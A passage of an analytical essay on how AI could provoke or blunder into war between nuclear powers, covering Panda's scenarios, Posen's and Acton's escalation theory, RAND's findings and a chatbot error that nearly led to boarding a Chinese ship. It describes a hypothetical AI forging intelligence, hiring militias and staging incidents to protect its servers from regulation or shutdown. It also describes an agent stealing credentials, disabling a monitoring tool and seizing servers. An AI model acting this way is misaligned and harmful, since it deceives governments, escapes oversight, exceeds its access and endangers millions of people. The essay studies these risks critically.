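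How far such a report should move A's leaders depends on how much more likely it would be if an attack were really coming. Let $p$ be their estimate that B will attack before they read the report and $p'$ their estimate afterwards. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{attack})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{no attack})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest analyst would publish such a report 60% of the time if B were about to attack and 20% of the time if it were not. The report would raise a peacetime estimate of the chance of attack from 1% to only about 3%. In a crisis where the leaders already put that chance at 30%, the report would raise their estimate to 56%, well above the 40% at which the leaders in the earlier illustration of Schelling's argument would strike first.

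A little suspicion greatly weakens the trick. If A's officers think there is an even chance that the account is a plant, and that a plant would publish the report 60% of the time whatever B was doing, their estimate rises only to 39%. They can discount the report because the analyst might be an AI, without having to prove that it is.

Panda concedes that this route works only if A has no comparable AI systems that could expose the fake. A must also be unable to check the base quickly, and a country with many satellites could probably get a look at it before long. C must first spend months or years telling the truth, though it need not have planned the lie from the start. An AI that supported itself by selling good analysis would build up the same trust, and could exploit it if its situation later changed.

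### Hired violence and borrowed alliances

Panda suggests that an AI with money might also finance a criminal group or militia to start violence along a disputed border between two nuclear powers. The state that was attacked would almost certainly notice a massacre, and would readily blame its neighbour if that neighbour had a history of supporting such groups. India and Pakistan are the obvious example. In 2019 a cross-border terrorist attack brought them into a crisis over disputed territory, and Johnson's summary for the Modern War Institute counts the angry social media posts of the time, with their implied nuclear threats, among the dangers.

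This route is the simplest technically but perhaps the hardest in practice. C has to find people who will kill for a client they have never met, do roughly what it wants at the right time, and keep quiet. Paid gunmen can take the money and disappear. If A captures one, it may learn that the order came through an unfamiliar channel, or the gunman may say he thought he was working for B.

The last of the five routes involves an ally. The United States and some other nuclear powers promise to defend allies that have no nuclear weapons, which is called extended deterrence. C could stage an incident against one of these allies, forcing its protector to respond or look unreliable. This differs from South Africa's plan to draw in its patron by revealing a bomb, because in Panda's version the AI draws in the patron without asking the ally.

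The ally's involvement makes A more likely to respond, because A now has a commitment to its ally as well as an injury to answer. But the AI also has to deceive another government, which creates another chance for somebody to ask questions. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a study of how smaller wars could draw in great powers, finds that the loose connection between patrons and the forces they backed helped to contain Cold War crises, because a patron could deny involvement and so back down. The study warns that AI could tighten this connection through shared surveillance and faster decisions. On balance it rates smaller wars as "somewhat likely" to raise the chance of a great-power war, but it leaves open whether deniability may still slow escalation and whether AI may help governments to manage crises.

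### Several routes at once

Any single route looks fragile, but the argument is stronger if one AI uses several together. A system that can run many copies of itself might do this more easily than a terrorist cell could. Suppose state A discovers an intrusion that seems to come from state B. An analyst with an excellent record reports that B is moving warheads, and then a threat arrives in B's name. A's officers would normally rely on checking one source against another, but here the sources agree because the AI is behind all of them.

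If the three reports were independent, and each was three times as likely to appear if an attack was coming as if it wasn't, together they would raise A's estimate of the chance of an attack from 30% to 92%. But all three come from C, so their agreement proves nothing about B. The United States guards against the same mistake by requiring two different kinds of sensor for a missile alert, which works because a fault in a satellite does not cause a fault in a radar. Political intelligence has no similar guarantee that its sources are independent. A can still protect itself by relying on sources that C could not plausibly reach, such as its own satellites or an informer in B's army.

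Success would also require good coordination and understanding of A's bureaucracy. More forgeries mean more chances for one to fail, and if A's investigators expose one, they will re-examine the others.

### What RAND found about nuclear routes

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by the RAND Corporation in May 2025, examines whether an AI could kill every human being through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the climate. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the report describes three ways AI could bring about the use of nuclear weapons. A government might give AI a part in its launch decisions. An AI might take over nuclear systems through computer networks if safeguards had weakened. Or it might deceive the people in charge, either with "soft" disinformation that convinces them a strike is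 necessary or with "hard" disinformation such as manipulated technical data. Panda's forged messages and invented warhead movements are examples of this third way.

RAND found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and scattered for the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter to kill everyone. This finding rests on the physical effects of the weapons, so better AI does not change it. Vermeer still calls such a war "cataclysmic", and the finding does not cover how hard it would be for an AI to start one.

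The team also listed four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity. An AI would need much less to set two states against each other.

| To cause extinction, an AI would need | To cause a war between A and B, it would need |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | A reason to want a crisis, or no such aim if the war is a by-product |
| Control of key physical systems, such as the means to launch missiles | No control of weapons, since A and B fire their own |
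| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing | The ability to mislead people for as long as A and B take to act |
| The ability to keep going without human maintainers | This ability only if it is to outlast a large nuclear war |

Vermeer adds that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. Wars, however, have often started without anyone intending them.

### Why an AI might want a crisis

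Panda accepts that a reasonably well-aligned AI, whose goals fit human interests, should not set out to cause a nuclear war. A deliberate plot therefore requires a badly aligned AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains how one could arise. Developers train an AI by rewarding its behaviour without knowing the goals behind it, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training. Almost any of those goals is easier to achieve with more resources and a better chance of survival. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% gave at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043.

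Panda gives a reason why an AI might want a war, which seeking resources does not in itself provide. Suppose that A and B, both nuclear powers, are competing to regulate advanced AI and the computing power behind it, and that their rules would affect the servers on which C runs. A crisis between them would help C if it kept them too busy or too hostile to act. *US v China* (2026), an opinion piece by Cory Alpert in The Straits Times, described Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 as a chance for the two leading AI powers to agree on real safeguards. A self-sovereign AI that stood to lose a great deal from such an agreement would have had some reason to spoil the visit.

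An AI might also act early because it expects people to act against it. Rendall and colleagues describe a trap in which people fear that an AI will gain power over them and the AI expects them to shut it down. Each may then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. The trap arises before the AI becomes superintelligent, because people could still stop it then. At that stage, the AI might be too weak to fight a government openly, so getting two governments to fight each other would be more attractive.

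Panda mentions that rivalry between self-sovereign AIs could also cause trouble. If AI C's competitor ran on servers in country B, C might want country A to attack those servers, whatever happened to the two countries afterwards.

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that an AI would not need overwhelming technology to take over much of the world, because divided opponents are easier to defeat. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. When he took the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. Francisco Pizarro reached Peru with 168 soldiers during a civil war between two Inca brothers. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque also relied on local quarrels when he seized ports around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo attributes these victories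 to a modest lead in technology and greater diplomatic skill, but says he is not a historian and is still unsure how the conquerors managed it.

The cases show that a small force can profit from other people's conflicts, but they are weaker evidence for catalytic war. Cortés openly recruited and led his allies, while the instigator of a catalytic war has to stay hidden from both sides. Most of the hostility also predated the Europeans' arrival. In highland Guatemala the Spaniards exploited a rivalry between two Maya peoples, while in Yucatán they had to search hard for a similar division. An AI would probably also be better at worsening a quarrel between nuclear powers than at creating one.

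The conquerors Kokotajlo describes also wanted to rule. An AI that wants only to keep its servers running needs only to distract a few officials in each country, rather than ruin both states.

### Why an AI might prefer peace

A nuclear war would destroy much of what an AI runs on. RAND's report similarly argues that if an engineered disease killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down. Power stations need operators, and networks and cooling systems need repairs. A conventional war could also do serious harm. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status is one of the most likely causes of a war between China and the United States. An AI that provoked that war to secure its supply of computing power could lose that supply in the first week.

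Data centres could also be targets. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that a state falling behind in AI might attack its rival's AI infrastructure, and notes that nobody knows how escalatory such an attack would be. A crisis would make such an attack more likely, so whether C gains from a crisis depends on what threatens it. If A and B are about to regulate C's servers together, a quarrel between them may protect it. But if A is considering bombing the servers in B, C is safer when the two states are on good terms.

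One possible reply from supporters of Panda's argument is that C may want only a crisis, which Panda explicitly allows for. A few weeks of hostility could be enough to end negotiations on AI. But C would control only the beginning of the crisis. Once both sides' forces are on alert, neither can easily stand down first, and C's extensive efforts to make the two sides' messages unreliable would make it even harder for them to stop.

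It is also possible that C would misjudge the danger. With invented numbers, suppose that C has a 40% chance of keeping its servers if it does nothing, because A and B will probably regulate them away. If it provokes a crisis and the crisis does not get out of hand, and if nobody finds out, that chance rises to 70%. Let $w$ be the chance that the crisis becomes a nuclear war, and $d$ the chance that A or B discovers C and shuts it down. Then the plot improves C's prospects if

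$$(1 - w)(1 - d) \times 0.7 > 0.4$$

With $w$ at 5% and $d$ at 20%, C's chance of survival is 53%, so the plot looks worthwhile. If $w$ is actually 40%, the chance falls to 34%, and C would do better to leave A and B alone. Even a very capable AI could get $w$ badly wrong, because nobody has data on how often a deliberately provoked crisis between nuclear powers leads to war.

The remaining reply is that C may not depend on what the war would destroy. Its copies might be in countries far from the fighting, though those countries would still need chips and spare parts from abroad. It seems more plausible that C would not care about the long term, for example because its only goal is to finish a task by Friday and a power failure the following month would do little to affect that goal.

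The replies leave out the other things C could do. In the example, C would prefer any option that gave it a better than 53% chance of keeping its servers. It could move to a country with looser rules, run more cheaply or pay a lawyer. Rendall and colleagues quote the suggestion that an AI could send copies of its code to foreign governments, ideally ones with little to lose, and offer to help them dominate the world. A government that accepted would be a powerful protector, and the AI would take much less risk than by plotting against two nuclear powers. The deal might still cause a war if other states demanded that the government give up the AI, but they would be blaming a government that really was involved.

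If C were discovered, it would lose its servers, and A and B would probably also agree on much stricter controls than the ones C had set out to prevent. Few things would bring them together as quickly as proof that an AI had tried to make them fight.

There is no known case of an AI trying to set two states against each other. AI agents did break into other organisations' computers in 2026, including Australian government servers, but this shows that they had the skill to do so, not that they wanted a war. An AI might still try to start a conflict deliberately if it were cornered, short-sighted or wrong about the odds. It would have to be able to deceive two governments, face a threat that a crisis would remove, and have no safer way out, which is an unusual combination. None of these conditions is needed for an AI to cause a crisis by accident, for example by breaking into the wrong network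 while looking for computing power.

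## The case that error and haste are a greater danger than intent

Long before they considered AI, strategists worked out how a nuclear war could begin without anybody wanting it. The political scientist Barry Posen argued in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, published in *International Security* in 1982, that a conventional war between two nuclear powers could turn nuclear because ordinary fighting would damage nuclear forces that nobody had set out to attack. Posen expanded the argument in the 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation*. An AI looking for computing power could cause the same kind of unintended damage as a navy protecting its convoys.

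The psychologist Paul Slovic and the cyber-policy scholar Herbert Lin expressed this view in the title of their 2 October 2026 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *AI doesn't need "superintelligence" or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. People who hold this view can accept everything Panda says about what a plotting AI could do, as long as they think such plots will be rare and dangerous mistakes will be common.

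### Posen's war in the northern seas

Posen's 1982 article describes a European war in which NATO must bring troops and supplies across the Atlantic while Soviet attack submarines try to sink the ships. NATO could protect the ships by hunting those submarines near their bases on the Kola Peninsula, in the far north-west of Russia. But the Soviet Union also kept many of its missile submarines there, which were an important part of its second-strike force. A crew listening for a submarine under Arctic waters cannot always tell which kind it has found. By sinking submarines to protect its convoys, NATO might therefore also gradually destroy some of the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

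The book also describes an air war over central Europe. NATO's bombers could not survive there without first destroying the radars that guided Soviet anti-aircraft missiles. Some of those radars would also have warned Moscow of a nuclear attack by aircraft. Soviet leaders would have been losing radar coverage of their western approaches just as hundreds of NATO aircraft, some able to carry nuclear bombs, flew towards them.

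Several things make it harder for leaders to notice the danger and stop. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, lists the security dilemma, the fog of war and offensive military doctrine as the main causes of inadvertent escalation in Posen's theory.

The security dilemma is that the steps one state takes to make itself safer often make another state less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote the classic paper on it, thought that fear of being exploited was its main cause. The idea usually explains peacetime arms races, but Posen applied it to wartime operations. NATO might sink submarines to protect its convoys, but Moscow would see its missile submarines disappearing, just as it would if NATO were preparing a first strike. NATO's leaders might not realise that they had frightened anyone, because people tend to assume that the other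 side knows their motives.

The fog of war is the confusion that comes with fighting. Missile submarines stay hidden by keeping silent, so an admiral who hears nothing from one for three days cannot tell whether its captain is being careful or the crew is dead. If the submarine was hit, the admiral also has little idea whether the enemy meant to hit it. Leaders in this position have to guess, and cautious ones may assume the worst.

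The last cause is the way military organisations plan. Officers tend to prefer offensive plans, because attacking lets them choose the time and place of battle. They write these plans in secret, and civilian leaders seldom study them closely. In a war, forces carry out their existing plans, so a president may approve "protecting the sea lanes" without knowing that this means sending submarines into Soviet home waters.

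In its Maritime Strategy, published in 1986, the US Navy openly planned to hunt Soviet missile submarines during a conventional war. Admiral James Watkins, then head of the Navy, argued that losing nuclear weapons would give Soviet leaders less reason to escalate and more reason to make peace. Posen expected the same losses to make them more desperate. The war never happened, so nobody knows who was right. They disagreed about whether a government that is losing its deterrent thinks mainly about its worsening odds or about how little time it has left to act.

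The Cuban missile crisis came closer to a real test. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface, a procedure the Navy considered safe. Washington had sent Moscow a description of the procedure, but the crew apparently never received it, and the Americans did not know that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo. One officer aboard later said the captain had ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo for firing, although other Soviet submariners doubted this. B-59 surfaced and went home. The episode supports Posen's account of how such a danger arises, but it isn't evidence of how often that danger would end in war.

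### When one satellite does two jobs

In Posen's examples, the danger comes from forces that are close together, such as two kinds of submarine in one sea. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, extended the theory in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) to satellites and communications that may be thousands of kilometres from the fighting. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect large conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. In a regional war they would help the United States intercept conventional missiles, so China or Russia would have a good military reason to attack the satellites. Such an attack would also weaken America's ability to detect an incoming nuclear strike.

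Acton describes three ways in which this could lead to nuclear use. The first is the familiar fear of losing one's nuclear forces by waiting. The second is "misinterpreted warning", where the victim takes an attack on a shared system as preparation for a nuclear strike, although the attacker only wanted an advantage in the conventional war. The third is the "damage-limitation window". A state may hope that, in a nuclear war, it could destroy some of the enemy's missiles before launch and shoot down others in flight, both of which require working satellites. When it starts to lose the satellites, it may feel compelled to act while it still can, even if its own nuclear weapons are safe.

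This last pathway weakens Schelling's remedy. Missile submarines at sea remove the fear of being disarmed, but they don't protect cities. A government that hopes to limit damage to its cities can still be in a hurry.

Acton also considers cyber operations, which pose a problem that missiles do not. Intruders begin in much the same way, by gaining and keeping access, whether they want to copy data from a warning network or shut it down. The victim may find them before they have done anything more, and then have to guess their purpose. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government listed attacks on its warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead it to consider using nuclear weapons.

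### An agent looking for spare servers

Suppose C, the AI in the earlier story, enters a network that carries warnings of nuclear missiles. A private satellite company in A uses one ground station to sell internet service to ships and farms and, under a military contract, to relay data from A's missile-warning satellites. A firm in B has told C to finish a very large calculation by Friday but given it too little computing power. C finds that the satellite company has idle servers.

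Everything C does next serves the calculation, but A's security staff see only the actions.

| What C does | Why C does it | How A could interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Maps the company's network | To find machines with spare capacity | Reconnaissance of a warning system |
| Copies an administrator's password | To start its own programs | Preparation to take control |
| Installs itself on several machines | So that a restart does not interrupt the work | A foothold for a later attack |
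| Turns off a monitoring tool | Because the tool keeps stopping its programs | An attempt to hide |
| Uses most of the processing power | To finish by Friday | Deliberate disruption of warning data |

The last step delays some of the satellite data by a few minutes, which matters a great deal because a missile's whole flight takes thirty minutes.

Posen's causes now appear one after another. A's staff cannot tell C's purpose from its code, and at first they don't know how many other networks it has entered, which is the fog of war. To find out, A's hackers break into servers in B and follow the trail back, which they consider defensive. B's officers discover the intrusion, know of nothing B has done to provoke it, and wonder whether A is preparing to attack. This is the security dilemma, and C is no longer involved in it. Meanwhile A's air force follows its standing plan for a possible attack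 on the warning system and disperses its nuclear bombers to other airfields. This makes them harder to destroy, but B sees them taking off.

Johnson describes a similar sequence with a human culprit. A third party attacks the systems through which a state commands its nuclear forces, and the victim believes that a rival is preparing to strike first. The culprit may cross this threshold without knowing it exists. C would be even less likely to know, since the satellite company's website probably does not mention its military contract.

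The condition that represents Schelling's argument, $p > S/W$, shows why a warning network is such a bad place for an accident. With the earlier figures, leaders who would lose 40 in a war they start ($S$) and 100 in one the enemy starts ($W$) strike first when they put the chance of an enemy attack ($p$) above 40%. Let a crisis have already pushed $p$ to 30%. A mysterious power cut at an army base might raise $p$ to 38%, and the leaders would still wait. The intrusion into the warning network might raise $p$ by the same amount, but it also raises $W$, because a country that cannot see the missiles coming will lose more when they arrive. If $W$ goes up to 130,

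$$\frac{S}{W} = \frac{40}{130} \approx 31\%$$

and 38% is now above the threshold. The numbers are invented, but the direction is not: this kind of incident makes leaders more afraid and also lowers the amount of fear they need before they act.

An AI differs from Posen's navies in ways that make escalation more likely in some respects and less likely in others. A president who learns what the submarines are doing can order them home, but B's government cannot order C to stop, and it may take days to find out that C exists. On the other hand, a navy can sink submarines one after another, while C has only slowed down some data. A has other sensors, its engineers can restart the servers, and its missiles are still in place. Governments also try to keep their most important warning traffic on separate, encrypted networks. In this scenario, nuclear war would require C to stumble on a connection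 that should not be there, during a severe crisis, while A's other sensors leave room for doubt. A conventional strike on B's hackers would require much less.

### Johnson's rungs and the speed of machines

Johnson's article examines how AI affects each of Posen's three causes. It treats escalation as a matter of perception, so avoiding it depends on each side knowing where the other's red lines are. Johnson also classes catalytic escalation as unintentional, alongside inadvertent and accidental escalation. This makes sense from the point of view of the two states, since neither meant to fight, even when a third party planned the conflict.

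To explain how states lose track of each other's red lines, Johnson uses Herman Kahn's picture of escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, from minor crises at the bottom to all-out nuclear war at the top. The gaps between the rungs are mostly psychological, and they work only if both sides have roughly the same ladder in mind. Johnson argues that AI adds new rungs and shortcuts between them, and that a state may misjudge which rung its rival thinks it is on. There is no agreed rung for an AI agent that runs calculations inside a warning network.

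Johnson describes several ways the security dilemma can make a conventional crisis worse. Nuclear states value their nuclear forces so highly that they may see weapons meant for defence as a threat to those forces. A frightened state may respond aggressively, and its rival, unaware of having frightened it, may mistake the response for unprovoked hostility. Fighting also leaves less time for decisions, which speeds up the cycle of action and reaction, and digital technology speeds it up further.

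Johnson connects this with the capability/vulnerability paradox. A military that relies on a resource, such as satellite data, gains a great deal from it but also gives its enemy a reason to attack that resource first. The military therefore has a reason to strike before the enemy does. An army that runs on AI depends on data centres and networks in the same way, so even a harmless intruder in those networks would worry it.

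Horowitz and colleagues argued much of this case in 2019, when they dismissed Elon Musk's warning that AI could cause a third world war as "overheated rhetoric". They thought ordinary military software deserved more attention. Their updated version of Posen's submarine hunt does not require any shooting. Missile submarines and mobile launchers are safe mainly because they are hard to find and follow. If a country believes its rival's AI can sift enough sensor data to track them, it may stop trusting its second-strike force, whether or not the AI works that well. The weaker side may then rely more heavily on nuclear weapons.

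Researchers also expected people's trust in machines to cause trouble. Under pressure, an operator may defer to a system that has usually been right, a tendency called automation bias. Older military software follows fixed rules and often fails in situations its designers did not foresee, and newer systems that learn from data can give wrong answers with high confidence ratings. But the researchers also thought that well-used automation could reduce accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis, for instance by processing warning data faster. Whether speed is dangerous or helpful depends on who uses the time it saves. If software identifies a threat in one minute instead of ten, a president can spend the other nine checking the warning, or a general can use them to strike earlier.

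They thought cautious government bureaucracies were unlikely to be among the first to adopt machine learning for high-risk work, a prediction that now looks wrong, at least outside nuclear operations. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, a memo about the strategy promised to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading AI models, at all levels of classification.

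In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, targeting software produced hundreds of strike coordinates and helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets, according to a Washington Post report cited by Air Force Times. Air Force Times also describes inquiries into a strike on a school. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that the military had used old intelligence that did not show the school. One question in the inquiries was whether a person had verified the target. The mistake in the data was human and could have killed people in any earlier war, but a staff that has to approve a thousand targets in a day has less time to notice that a map is out of date.

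### The Chinese ship

During the same war, an AI error nearly led to an American operation against a nuclear power. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring, an intelligence report had circulated within the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to intercept the ship.

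The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command, which runs America's special forces. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, which the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had supplied. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst did not catch the mistake, used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent the report out.

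CNN's four sources agreed that the military had planned to intercept the ship. Later retellings are unclear about which sources gave the other details, but Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces paragraphs from CNN's article in which two of the sources said that armed troops were preparing to board. One of those two and a third source said that military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report, found that the analyst had used AI to produce it, discovered the chatbot's error, and called off the operation. One source described the report as "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

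CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or one made for the government, though a former senior official told CNN that the two are not necessarily very different. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command did not respond to CNN's questions. The story therefore depends on four anonymous people, who agree on the main points.

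The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence. Officers who see a chatbot's answer on a screen may remember that chatbots make things up, but they have less reason to ask where the same answer came from when it reaches them with the usual headings and classification marks. A template gave the chatbot's mistake the kind of trust that Panda's imaginary online analyst had to spend months or years earning.

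The case is good evidence that a false report can travel far through a military before anyone checks it. It is much weaker evidence about rogue AI, because no AI acted alone. The chatbot answered a question, a person believed the answer, and other people planned the operation. There was no third party and no misattribution. If the boarding had gone ahead and led to fighting, the cause would have been an accident inside one state's intelligence system.

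People also caught the error in time, though it's unclear how reassuring that is. Officials questioned the report when it mattered most, as armed troops were about to act on it. But they checked it at the last moment, and nothing in the accounts of the episode suggests that a rule required them to. CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI tools and have no common standard for checking their output. CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

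The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one person's opinion, and an older case gives some reason to doubt it. In the summer of 1993, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks while China denied the charge. The two governments then agreed to an inspection in the Saudi port of Dammam, where Saudi officials and American advisers found none of the chemicals. China demanded an apology and Washington refused, but the dispute did not lead to fighting.

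False intelligence about a Chinese cargo was therefore possible long before chatbots, and two nuclear powers got through it without fighting. They had several weeks to resolve it, the United States was not at war in the region, and the inspectors came aboard with China's consent. In 2026, armed troops were going to board during a war. If the crew had resisted and some had died, China would have found it much harder to settle for demanding an apology. Even then, Beijing could have chosen protests or sanctions over force, so "almost started a crisis" seems a safer description.

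A simple count shows why more such cases are likely even if the software keeps improving. Let $N$ be the number of AI-assisted intelligence reports that a military produces in a year, $e$ the share that contain a false and alarming claim, and $c$ the share of those that somebody catches before anyone acts. The number that get through is

$$N \times e \times (1 - c)$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose analysts use a chatbot to write 50,000 reports a year, one in every 5,000 contains an alarming error, and checkers catch 90% of those errors. One false report then gets through each year. If the chatbot later lets analysts write five times as many reports, and the busier checkers catch only 80% of the errors, ten get through each year, even though the chatbot is no less accurate. To get back to one, the military would have to cut the chatbot's error rate to a tenth or find enough checkers to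 catch 98% of its alarming errors.

### Frequent errors and rare plots

Whether error is the greater danger depends on how often errors and deliberate plots occur and how likely each is to end in war. A plot is more likely to end in war because the plotter, C, picks a moment when A and B are nervous, hides its tracks and tries again if the first attempt fails. An error comes at a random time, usually when tensions are low, and the system that made it does not try to hide it. For example, the chatbot did not argue when officials looked into its claim about the ship.

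But errors can cause a war without the unusual conditions that a plot requires. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI systems cause 200 alarming incidents a year between nuclear rivals, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to war. The yearly risk of war from errors is then about 0.2%. If an AI seriously tries to start a war once a century and has a 10% chance of succeeding, the yearly risk from plots is 0.1%. With an attempt every 25 years, the risk from plots would be 0.4%, higher than the risk from errors.

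The record so far supports the view that error is the greater danger, since neither the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face nor the analyst's chatbot was trying to start a war. But that is to be expected while AI systems are still fairly easy to catch, and a sufficiently capable AI that did intend to start a war might leave evidence that looks like an error. The record is therefore weak evidence about AI systems much more capable than those of 2026.

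In *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (2020), Slovic and Lin argued that people are badly equipped to make decisions about nuclear weapons. Quick, intuitive thinking copes poorly with very large numbers, so a million deaths do not feel ten times as bad as a hundred thousand. People choosing between security and the lives of foreign civilians also tend to pick the option that is easiest to defend to others, which is usually security. Leaders under time pressure rely more on this kind of thinking, whether the alarm comes from a plot or a bug.

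Horowitz and colleagues share much of this view but know of no accidental war, which is the main difficulty for it. They write that accidents have often raised tensions, and that nuclear states have spent enormous sums on preventing unintended escalation. Those precautions may explain the good record, but they were made for radars, missiles and human officers. The rule that two kinds of sensor must agree before a missile alert, for example, would not have stopped the report about the Chinese ship. A rule requiring officers to trace an alarming claim back to the original intelligence before acting on it probably would have. It would also have a fair chance of exposing a forgery an AI had planted deliberately.

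## The case that states would not be drawn into war

Whether an AI plots a war or accidentally interferes with a satellite network, governments would have to do the fighting, and sceptics doubt that they would. Most of these sceptics are arguing about whether leaders would let machines launch nuclear weapons, whether AI could disarm a nuclear power, or which dangers deserve attention, rather than about Panda's idea. But their arguments also apply to the last two steps towards war, where A chooses a response and B decides whether to hit back.

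### Leaders keep the decision to themselves

In a King's College London study of simulated crises, language models turned to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Peter W. Singer, a strategist who writes about military technology, accepts this figure but thinks it would matter only if a president let an AI make the decision or followed its advice blindly. He expects no politician to do either.

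Singer argues that elected leaders would not let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone decide on a nuclear strike, and that voters would punish anyone who proposed it. Autocrats are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which were for AI to be used in nuclear decisions.

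Armed forces also have little need for such a system. AI helps them find and hit moving targets, as it did for American and Israeli forces thousands of times in the 2026 war with Iran, but nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners have chosen in advance.

If Singer is right, the authority to launch rests with people, not machines, so to start a nuclear war C has to deceive someone whose own country would suffer the retaliation. But the Pentagon's Irregular Warfare Center describes three rival powers rapidly building AI into their nuclear infrastructure without agreeing what human control means in practice. This is consistent with Singer, because such AI could sort warning data without any authority over a launch, but it could still shape what the leader believes. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* makes a similar point, calling the "human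 in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient.

Singer accepts that leaders can be fooled. American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images online and shared them. Singer also warns that manoeuvrable hypersonic missiles, which sensors detect late, could leave leaders less than ten minutes to respond, compared with 15 to 30 minutes for older missiles. People under such pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days but had time to drop them.

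### The complaint about attention

Singer also objects to how much money and effort goes into studying machines that start nuclear wars. Government agencies, foundations and AI companies have paid for scores of such studies, but Singer thinks arms races, misjudgement and faster weapons deserve more attention.

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, compares the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to a guided missile that veers off course after people have launched it, and thinks observers were wrong to treat them as signs of bad intentions. Biddle also argues that people who warn of extinction remain vague about how a language model would cause it, while few people seemed to care that an analyst's chatbot had nearly led American troops to board a Chinese ship. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds that executives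 are getting rich while talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and "AI war machines".

This is a criticism of priorities, and it could be correct even if a rogue AI were quite capable of provoking a war. Biddle's view of the ship incident also counts against the idea that states would not be drawn in. Biddle believes the incident could have led to a war with China and even to human extinction, which goes further than RAND's finding about nuclear war. If a careless analyst could bring two nuclear powers that close to fighting, a deliberate forger might too.

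### Why it is hard to disarm a nuclear power

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think it will be hard for AI to undermine nuclear deterrence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, they say a state could remove a rival's second-strike capability by destroying all of its weapons at once, disabling the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or building defences that stop the surviving missiles.

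Submarines are the main obstacle to locating all of a state's nuclear weapons. Radar is of little use in seawater, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. On land, even a country with poor AI can afford to hide its mobile launchers under netting or among decoys.

Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to fire back if Britain has been destroyed. Winter-Levy says the United States might spend $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a missile defence system that could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

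A calculation with invented numbers shows how demanding a perfect first strike is. Suppose that B has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each of A's 10 submarines and a 99% chance for each of A's 100 mobile launchers. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying them all is

$$0.9^{10} \times 0.99^{100} \approx 0.35 \times 0.37 \approx 0.13$$

A breakthrough in detection might reveal many of the weapons at once, which would raise B's odds above 13%. But B could not test the attack beforehand, and it could lose several cities if it made one mistake.

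Winter-Levy and Lalwani discuss an attack by one state on another, but the same facts would help A resist a trick by C. A's admirals would be slow to believe a report that B had located all their submarines. A's leaders, however frightened, would know that they could not disarm B by striking first.

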